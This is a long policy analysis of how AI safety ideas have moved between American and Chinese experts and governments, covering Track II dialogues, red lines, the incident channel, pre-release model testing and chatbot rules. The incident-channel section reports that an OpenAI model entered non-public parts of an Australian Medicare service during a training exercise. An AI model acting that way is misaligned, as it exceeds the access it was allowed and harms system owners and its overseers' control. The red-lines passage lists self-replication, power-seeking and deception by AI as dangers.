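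After five years of meetings, Tsinghua's researchers could have helped by telling Chinese officials that the Americans were serious and that the principle was not a trap, but no public document or official testimony shows that they did. As with the ABM Treaty, there is good evidence that experts on both sides discussed the idea and little evidence that it reached the leaders through them. The agreement in Lima probably resulted mainly from official pressure, with the dialogue making it somewhat easier to reach.

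In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, of the same Tsinghua center, proposed filling gaps in the statement by bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and working out more detailed controls. Sun considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications systems unrealistic, and wanted the two countries to agree on red lines for its use. If a future official agreement sets the same red lines that the dialogue has already published, the case that the dialogue influenced it will be much stronger than it is for the Lima statement.

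### Glossaries, non-state actors and red lines

The Brookings and Tsinghua glossary gives parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. The two teams started it because they kept finding they meant different things by the same words. Xiao said they were encouraged that the five officially recognized nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

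Dong Ting, who joined the Tsinghua team in 2023 to work on terminology, said the aim was not always to agree on a definition. When the group discussed "meaningful human control," for example, it tried to understand how each country's experience with technology and security affected its reading of the phrase. This could help a negotiator avoid an agreement that the two governments would interpret differently. The National Committee's delegates had a similar problem in 2025, when they noted that *anquan* does not correspond neatly to "AI security" as Americans use it.

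No official text is known to have copied a definition from the glossary, though such copying would be easy to trace. China Focus points out that no mechanism brings the glossary's definitions into NIST's standards work, and recommends that NIST and TC260 each appoint someone to follow the Track II dialogues. A definition can help a negotiator without appearing in a standard, but such use leaves no public trace.

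The Brookings dialogue has also worked on the danger that terrorists or criminals will use AI. By May 2026 Brookings had published a report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the report as progress. Later that month, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Bessent said new official talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors."

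The timing fits, but the phrase is too common to show borrowing. American experts had worried about terrorists and AI for years, and TC260 had already written about "extremists or terrorists" misusing models in September 2025. A more obvious cause is that Anthropic had begun briefing the administration in April on Claude Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. Gewirtz thought this was what made the administration take AI safety seriously.

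Chinese interest in the risk of terrorists making weapons with AI is less settled. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese experts had long been more skeptical of this risk than Americans. He tentatively suggested that this was because China feels threatened mainly by the United States and less by foreign terrorists. Gewirtz called this "a bad take" and thought Chinese experts simply had different assumptions about what AI could do. If Sheehan is right about their past skepticism, a joint report from Brookings and Tsinghua would show that at least some Chinese experts had moved toward the American view. They might have done so because of the dialogue or because the models had become more dangerous.

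Of the dialogues' products, the scientists' red lines are the most likely to leave a recognizable trace in government policy, because they are short and specific. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, greatly help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers. The day after they agreed on the list, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm," according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a post by the research group FAR.AI. This is unusually good evidence that the scientists reached senior officials, but the officials may have expressed enthusiasm out of politeness.

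Chinese officials were using the phrase "red lines" before this meeting, which may be part of why the scientists chose it. Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, two months before the scientists met in Beijing. Around the same time, seven Chinese government departments issued a document on future industries with a section on red lines for safety, according to AI Safety in China.

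Any influence from the dialogue would have to show in the list's contents. The closest match is the July 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which has red lines for weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. The laboratory also co-hosted the scientists' meeting in Shanghai that month, and its director now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, so the scientists' ideas could plausibly enter Chinese standards through the laboratory. But American and British researchers had published similar lists of dangers in 2023, and the laboratory used their tests, so it did not need the dialogue to learn about these dangers.

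The phrase "red lines" has spread from one unofficial text to another. In September 2025, Nobel laureates and AI developers called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* found that many of them, including the Chinese scientists Zhang Ya-Qin and Huang Tiejun, had also signed the scientists' earlier list. A month later, the National Committee's delegates asked both governments to promote red lines at the United Nations. Counting these texts separately would overstate how many people reached the idea independently.

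### What former negotiators expect

In 2026, Kimmel asked two groups what an official dialogue on AI safety could achieve. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other was six people involved in Track II work or AI safety. Both groups gave twelve possible topics separate ratings from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks.

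Both groups thought cooperation on these topics would be valuable. But the former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

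- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The survey is too small to support fine distinctions. In a group of six, one person who changes a rating from 1 to 5 moves the average by two-thirds of a point. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so they may not represent former negotiators or Track II participants in general. The former officials were all American, which leaves out the Chinese officials whose cooperation any talks would need. Some of the topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of American and Chinese documents, which was a search for promising subjects. Participants may also have rated nuclear risk as a feasible topic because Biden and Xi had already agreed on it.

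Even so, the ranking agrees with other observers' reports. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators still focused mainly on content, and that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress with them. Proposals to keep cyber, biological and chemical capabilities from bad actors seemed more viable.

The gap between the two groups in the survey has more than one possible explanation. Optimists may be more likely to join Track II dialogues, or the dialogues may make people optimistic. The former officials may also have judged AI talks by the failure of earlier talks on other subjects. Kimmel recalls, for example, that the Chinese military did not connect the US defense secretary's call during the 2023 spy balloon crisis, although the two countries had set up a telephone link for such crises.

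### Are the participants fooling themselves?

People who attend these dialogues have chosen to talk to the other country, and they may have little contact with policymakers. China Focus argues that the American participants and the security experts who brief Congress work in largely separate professional circles. If so, an idea can persuade everyone at a dialogue without reaching anyone who could act on it.

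Many Chinese participants' institutions are close to the state, so Americans cannot always tell whether a Chinese expert is offering a personal opinion or repeating an official position. But those ties also make a foreign idea more likely to reach a Chinese official than if it went through an independent expert whom no official consults.

Other critics think talks are a way to avoid action. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends narrow talks backed by strong pressure through export controls. Kimmel reports a similar view among American hawks, who think long negotiations help China by delaying changes it doesn't want. Guest and Williams mention a complaint that the United States has to make concessions just to get China to talk. These criticisms apply better to official talks than to Track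 II, where participants have no authority to trade away export controls. Still, a government could point to an active unofficial dialogue as a reason to put off an official one.

The participants know the criticism. In May 2026 Xiao hosted a podcast, Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026), with a segment titled "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?" But the participants are also the main source of evidence for their own influence. Kahl and Forrest were describing a project they had worked on or paid for. The wider research has the same problem. Scott Singer, who co-wrote the fullest account of how foreign safety ideas reached CnAISDA, also convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment. This gives him better access to the people involved, but also a reason to think such contacts matter.

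Writing from outside the Brookings dialogue, MacCarthy and Schonander say it helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. Yet Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center and takes part in the dialogue, called that meeting, the Biden administration's one attempt at official AI talks, "shambolic." He said the two governments had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. His account suggests that any groundwork laid by five years of unofficial talks was weak.

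Edelman and Hass make fairly modest claims for their own dialogue. Edelman said it depends on mutual interest rather than trust, so the governments' suspicion of each other is no reason to stop. He said Track II participants may contribute better ideas than officials would otherwise have, but he did not claim that they have more access than official negotiators. Governments can use or ignore these ideas. He compared this to a United Nations group of cybersecurity experts he had taken part in, whose conclusions governments were also free to ignore.

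Hass added that progress is "very jagged", with several rounds that may seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a good deal. He may well be right, but this makes the dialogue's value hard to test, because a participant can always say the useful round is still to come. Edelman's point about busy officials is easier to check, because he and Kahl have both worked in the US government and could identify decisions there that drew on the dialogue. In the two public conversations, neither names an American policy that began as a Chinese participant's idea.

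## What have official talks between the two governments passed on?

Official talks on AI between the United States and China have produced one fairly clear case of an idea moving from one government to the other. In September 2026, American officials proposed that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents, and China agreed to a channel for doing so. Most of the two governments' announcements since 2024 have been plans to talk or principles that both already held.

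### Geneva, May 2024

The governments first met to discuss AI on May 14, 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks. About nine officials from each country talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer.

The two delegations were poorly matched. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the American team as technical experts facing political and foreign policy officials. China's foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, with the CAC, MIIT and other agencies that deal with AI in supporting roles. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China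 AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, as climate talks had been.

Afterward the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. The governments issued no joint statement and agreed on no project. Kimmel, the former diplomat who surveyed negotiators, writes that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances."

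MacCarthy and Schonander say the mismatch let the discussion drift into politics and trade. Asia Society thinks both sides lacked technical expertise because diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the channel. Chhabra and Center were policy officials, so Asia Society is probably right about who led, though specialists may well have come with them. Either way, the people with authority to speak for China had not come to discuss model testing.

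The channel did not outlast the Biden administration. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue it but found little interest, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times story.

It is hard to name an idea that passed between the governments in Geneva. Sandia National Laboratories calls the results modest, and the nuclear statement six months later repeated a principle that Washington had already made public. TC260's first framework, released four months after the meeting, contains American wording, but that wording comes from an executive order available online, so the Chinese drafters did not need the meeting to find it.

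### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Official interest returned because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their systems first. MacCarthy and Schonander report that this group grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

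Bessent warned that criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack American banks at scale. By early May, American officials were telling the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Beijing was more guarded. When a reporter asked about the talks on May 7, the foreign ministry had "no information available at this time," according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

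There is good evidence that Mythos changed minds in Washington. Officials said it did, and an administration that had ignored Sullivan's advice for over a year reversed itself within weeks. The evidence about Beijing is weaker because it comes mostly from Americans and because Chinese leaders had already been calling for AI monitoring and emergency response since 2025. Even if Mythos alarmed both governments, that would not be a transfer of ideas between them, because neither had to learn of the danger from the other.

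Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May, and their governments then said quite different things about it. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors." Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails'" while the two countries were competing. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson spoke of AI's contribution to human progress and did not mention non-state actors. The White House made no formal announcement.

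The American concern did appear two months later in Shanghai, where the chair's statement at the World AI Conference called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. The idea could have come from the summit or from TC260's own earlier warning about terrorists.

### AI joins the trade talks

The two governments next discussed AI on September 20, during the eighth round of trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue held as part of those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

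AI ended up with the Treasury largely because Trump trusted Bessent. He had put Bessent in charge of trade talks with China, and the AI dialogue grew out of those. Asia Society points out that the Treasury is not normally a major player on AI and that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate all the agencies that wanted to take part. Trade negotiators can reach their leaders quickly, which the Geneva delegations apparently could not do to much effect. But trade negotiators are less able to discuss how a model behaves in a test, and their usual work is trading concessions.

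### Two texts from Washington

Xi made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Each government then published its own list of results. AI is the seventh item on the Chinese list, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese versions.

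| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
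| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The two governments' sentences follow the same order and share most of their words, so officials almost certainly settled the text together. But they use different names for AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, and the White House announced that Xi had accepted it. China's own English text uses "AI" instead, even in the name of the dialogue, so the term has not passed from the United States to China.

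The difference could cause confusion later, because AI researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. A Chinese official who read the American name that way might think the dialogue excluded the models that companies sell today.

Neither text contains an agenda. In November Bessent said he expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), China's public summary listed neither topic.

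This silence is weak evidence that China objects. China already requires checks before release, and Xi has long called for human control of AI. But the Chinese checks mostly concern forbidden content, while the American ones mostly concern hacking and weapons. That difference would be a good subject for a technical meeting. China may also not have decided what it wants. Xiao (2026) wrote in early September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda and had left many of the proposals to the Americans.

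The White House also put a limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," Stan reported. This leaves little room for China's preferred approach, which gives the United Nations the central role.

### Was there a November round?

The governments had promised another exchange in or by November. On November 11 Bessent said that the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He may have meant only the September agreement. Six days later EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a date.

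There appears to be no public report of a separate round of talks. The officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, as the round. If a separate round happened, neither government seems to have published anything from it.

The two governments' accounts of Shenzhen also differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." Later in the interview, he described a narrower agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, includes both statements.

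China's foreign ministry reported that Xi had called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. It said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence." EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism the leaders had agreed on.

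If Bessent's account is right, the presidents went well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A rule for all major military operations would affect drones, missile defense and cyberattacks. But it would be unclear how much a person must do to be "involved", since someone who has a few seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in some sense.

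Xi may also have repeated his general line about human control, which Bessent then took as a military commitment. A written statement published by both governments would settle the matter, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Even if such a statement confirmed the commitment, human control is an old idea in both countries, and only extending it to conventional weapons would be new. So far, only the American side has publicly described that extension.

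### Warning the other government about an incident

The incident channel is the best-documented example of an idea passing between the two governments in official talks. American officials were exploring an emergency channel by May, four months before Xiao suggested official contact points for AI emergencies on September 3. The Americans proposed an alert system on September 20 and had Beijing's written agreement to a channel within a week.

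The Americans supplied a proposal for a warning channel more than a new concept. TC260's 2025 guidelines already directed companies to notify regulators of AI emergencies, and the two countries had telephone links for other kinds of crisis. In May, a senior American official described the plan as a channel like those the two countries have in many other areas.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That hotline was actually a teletype link, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 because important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Written messages gave each leader an exact text and time to think.

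Officials who have a communication link also need to know when to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in 1971 on what they would report to each other, and in 1987 they agreed to open permanent centers for exchanging notifications. A usable AI channel would also need an agreement on what to report and permanent centers to handle the notifications.

| What a channel needs | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China on AI, early December 2026 |
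|---|---|---|
| A threshold | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war | Undefined; the Americans proposed threats to national security |
| Staff | Operators who test the line every hour, and later a center in each capital | Unannounced |
| A duty to act | Notify the other side at once, and try to make the weapon harmless | Bessent expects prompt notice; neither government has said what happens next |

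The threshold is harder to set for AI than for nuclear weapons. In June 2026, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the intrusion would have done little damage, but China's security agencies could have taken it for American espionage, so a quick explanation would have been valuable. A threshold would cover such a case if it were based on the chance of a misunderstanding rather than on damage.

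Christopher LaRoche makes a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes' summary, he argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao's list of what to report is more concrete than anything the governments have published. It includes unexpected behavior by frontier models, major cyber events, failures that affect critical infrastructure, and newly discovered vulnerabilities. Reporting vulnerabilities would be difficult for both governments because intelligence agencies like to keep some for their own use.

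A government also cannot pass on a warning it has not received, and companies usually discover these incidents first. Australia's government, for example, did not hear about the Medicare case until September. American developers must by law report incidents to states such as California and New York, so state officials would have to alert the federal government before it could alert China's. China's emergency guidelines direct reports toward national regulators, but companies are not required to follow them.

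A hotline works only if someone answers it, and the American and Chinese militaries have a poor record on this. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two defense ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the top White House official for Asia, complained that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. China's defense ministry did not take the American call during the 2023 balloon crisis, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

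These failures suggest that Beijing has treated answering a call as a sign of good relations, while Washington most wants the line when relations are bad. A technical contact might work better than a military one, because an engineer can explain a faulty AI agent to another engineer without making a political concession. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Named contacts on both sides and regular test messages would be the easiest early evidence that the AI channel exists in practice.

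### What should the talks aim for?

The main disagreement is over whether the governments should try to restrict AI development. Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official who wants narrow talks backed by export controls, argues for safety agreements that would probably constrain AI development somewhat in China and modestly in the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report this view, reject it because it would turn the talks into an arms control negotiation. They want specialists from both governments to share what they know about a short list of technical risks, without either side making concessions.

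MacCarthy and Schonander take their model from Sheehan, who proposed "AI safety in parallel" in July 2026. Under this approach, each country acts on a risk to protect its own people, whatever the other country does. Talks can still help each side learn better methods of testing and safeguarding models and find out whether the other understands the dangers. Without information, Sheehan writes, leaders will assume that their rival is ignoring safety to win.

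Sharing a safety method can also strengthen a rival. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure either gain that precisely, and a method for detecting a model's hacking skill may also help someone build that skill into a model. If sharing methods directly looks too risky, he would have the two sides discuss their general approach to testing.

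Which side is right depends on the safety measure. A company that protects its model from thieves makes its own country safer even if foreign companies do nothing, so governments don't need an agreement for that. But each government may be willing to delay the release of a powerful model by six months only if the other does too, in which case parallel action leaves both racing. Sheehan concedes that the approach may prove insufficient and treats binding agreements as a bonus. McGuire's approach addresses the harder case, but it would need some way to check that Chinese and American companies were keeping to the limits. Asia Society doubts that either government yet has an institution able to ensure that such an agreement is kept. It expects a process of at least one to two years rather than a single treaty. That process could combine technical evaluation channels, political oversight and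 narrow confidence-building measures on risks both sides already recognize.

Industry analyst Paul Triolo wants something in between, a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on subjects such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is also too ambitious for now.

Xiao's proposal is close to Sheehan's but gives more attention to politics. It starts with misuse by non-state actors and suggests that the two governments might name kinds of infrastructure that no one should attack with AI. A joint technical group would compare testing methods, and talks on less sensitive subjects, such as protecting children, would let both governments show goodwill. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's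 access to advanced chips. The presidents met anyway, but no one has yet tested whether specialists could also work under such conditions.

Xiao's article also contains a small sign of how ideas move around these talks, clearer than any in the official texts of 2026. It describes an "expertise-authority gap," a phrase central to Asia Society's analysis a few months earlier. Asia Society used it mainly for a split among government agencies, whereas Xiao uses it for the gap between governments and the companies and universities that understand the technology. The phrase is unusual enough that Xiao probably took it from the American think tank, directly or secondhand, and adapted it.

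## What has the United States taken from China?

Xiao could read Asia Society's analysis in English, but few American officials read Chinese. Most of what they know about Chinese AI policy comes from a small group of translators and analysts, who have put many of the important Chinese rules into English. Even so, nobody appears to have traced an American AI safety rule to a Chinese one. People in Washington use China more as an argument about regulation, usually against it, than as a source of rules.

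### The translators

DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, translates laws and regulations, including drafts. CSET also translates technical documents, such as TC260's test for chatbots. The Carnegie Endowment mostly publishes analysis based on Chinese sources, and Concordia AI writes its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in English from Beijing. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese reports and commentary about once a week in his newsletter, ChinAI.

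Some of this work reaches Congress through expert testimony. In June 2019, Ding and Helen Toner of CSET both testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose annual reports to Congress cite CSET translations. But Congress created the commission to study what the relationship with China means for national security. Its staff read Chinese AI documents to learn what a rival is doing, while the officials in Rose's account of lesson-drawing look abroad for programs they might adopt.

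The choice of what to translate affects what Americans think China is doing. ChinAI's readers vote on the next document, and in one 2026 vote they picked CAICT's invitation to companies to register for new safety tests. The announcement had few details, so Ding translated a CAICT research report from the previous November, telling readers he had got through only half of its 40 pages. One of his highlights was a Peking University finding that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree made DeepSeek's R1 model reason without stopping. Ding had earlier made a mistake about the scope of CAICT's tests, which few of his readers could have caught.

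Concordia AI's newsletter covers safety, so regular readers may overestimate how much time Chinese officials spend on catastrophic risk. Someone who reads only China Media Project, which emphasizes censorship, may think officials spend no time on it.

One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a collection of short comments by China specialists, argues that Western coverage often overlooks three unofficial draft AI laws by Chinese legal scholars. The draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would impose a penalty of at least twelve months' wages on a company that retaliates against an employee for reporting safety concerns. It would also require providers of AI agents to let users withdraw an agent's permissions and shut it down. A draft from the China University of Political Science and Law would make the developer of a foundation model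 share liability for misuse it knew or should have known about. The contributor recommends the drafts as a source of ideas that other countries haven't tried, but no American legislature appears to have taken one up.

Chinese readers have access to much more American material. Many Chinese AI experts read English, and publishers and journalists translate for people who don't. In 2020 CITIC Press published a Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of AI. *Beijing Youth Daily* and Tencent had already relayed American work on deepfakes. Another ChinaFile contributor argues that China's AI industry takes its vocabulary from Silicon Valley, including "Constitutional AI," Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles.

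This imbalance makes American borrowing somewhat easier to check than Chinese borrowing. An American drafter who used a Chinese rule would probably have found it through one of a few public translations or an analyst who writes about them. Borrowing could still happen in a private conversation, but the lack of a trail is stronger evidence against borrowing in the American case than in the Chinese one.

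### Government testing before release

Testing AI models before release is the American policy most likely to have been borrowed from China. China has required a safety assessment and registration for public chatbots since 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked President Biden's order that developers share safety test results, but in May 2026 it started planning its own reviews of new models. Carvao (2026) wrote in the Forbes column *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the American effort closely resembled a tool already in China's system.

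President Trump signed the resulting executive order on June 2. As set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough at it to count as "covered frontier models."
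2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners."
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get early access, though many accounts say they end at public release. The government could therefore see a model well over a month before the public does. The draft that Trump nearly signed in May allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

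| | China's chatbot rules | American order |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Public services that could sway opinion | Models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold |
| Duty | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Who tests | The company or an assessor it hires, with review by the regulator | The government |
| What they test for | 31 risks, mostly in what the model says | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
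| If the model does badly | Officials can withhold acceptance of the filing | No power to block release |
| Main purpose | Control of public information | Repair of software before attackers can use the model |

The two systems have little in common beyond their timing. The order contains none of the distinctive features of the Chinese test, such as the fixed pass marks or the questions a model must refuse. It never mentions China either, though that means little by itself, because an American president is unlikely to credit Beijing in an executive order. The order also has several closer sources.

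- Free Malaysia Today's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), an AFP story, names Anthropic's Mythos as the immediate cause of the change in policy, and recalls Biden's order as an earlier American version.
- CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and on May 5 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
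- The same day, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, proposed voluntary testing with the tools that CAISI and the government's cybersecurity agency already had. Dean Ball had been an AI adviser in the same White House.
- Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, pointed to the Food and Drug Administration, as Lawfare reported. The signed order rejects that approach, because the agency can keep a drug off the market.

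Some officials also had a foreign model in mind, but it was British. The New York Times reported in *White House Considers Vetting A.I. Models Before They Are Released* (2026) that a review process "could be similar to one being developed in Britain." By the next morning, Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) had turned that possible similarity into a claim of borrowing, calling the plan "modeled after Britain's approach" and crediting the Times.

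No public evidence shows that the order's drafters drew on China's rules. Carvao claims only that the two countries follow a similar pattern, in which each government wants to look at powerful models early because enforcement after release may come too late. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments from the Atlantic Council, Matt Petit finds that the order mirrors Chinese measures "on the surface" and then lists the differences. By political scientists' definitions, this is only partial convergence.

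### A voluntary review that companies cannot easily refuse

American practice moved closer to China's after the order, although the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the events. On June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to Fable. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

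*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached the same conclusion in June, calling the program a de facto licensing regime. China's filing system had become one in much the same way. American officials didn't need to study China to do this. Officials in both countries found that they could turn a notice into a request for permission, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill will usually do as it asks.

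The comparison can't go much further because the administration has kept the details private. It finished its framework for the reviews in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.) Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework adapts any passage from a Chinese rule.

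The White House's AI vetting plan reportedly differs from the Chinese system by exempting open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Axios also reports in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that nothing in the framework restricts such models after their release. In China, a company that offers the public a chatbot built on an open model still has to satisfy the CAC.

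### Companion chatbots

Rules for companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners, are much more alike in the two countries. California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The CAC published draft rules on "human-like" AI services in late December 2025 and issued the final version in 2026.

| Subject | California's SB 243 | The CAC's December 2025 draft |
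|---|---|---|
| Saying that it is a machine | When a reasonable person might think it was human | To all users |
| Reminder to take a break | Every three hours, for users known to be minors | After two hours of continuous use, for everyone |
| Talk of suicide | A published protocol, with referral to crisis services | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
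| Children | No sexually explicit images of the chatbot's making | A special mode for minors, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | Security assessments for large services, and inspection by regulators |

California cannot have copied the CAC's draft, because its lawmakers had been working on their bill since January 2025. They could have used older Chinese rules, since the interim measures of 2023 already required providers to keep minors from becoming dependent on generative AI. But a more obvious reason for the bill was the suicide of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had formed an attachment to a chatbot character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company and later campaigned with the bill's author.

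The dates better fit China borrowing from the United States. The CAC's draft came out ten weeks after California's governor signed SB 243, and both deal with suicide, long sessions and children's use. New York had also passed a law requiring reminders every three hours and a suicide protocol. But China had limited children's time on video games for years, so a warning after two hours was hardly a new idea for its regulators, and it differs from the American three-hour interval. The CAC's plan to have a person take over a conversation also goes well beyond the California law.

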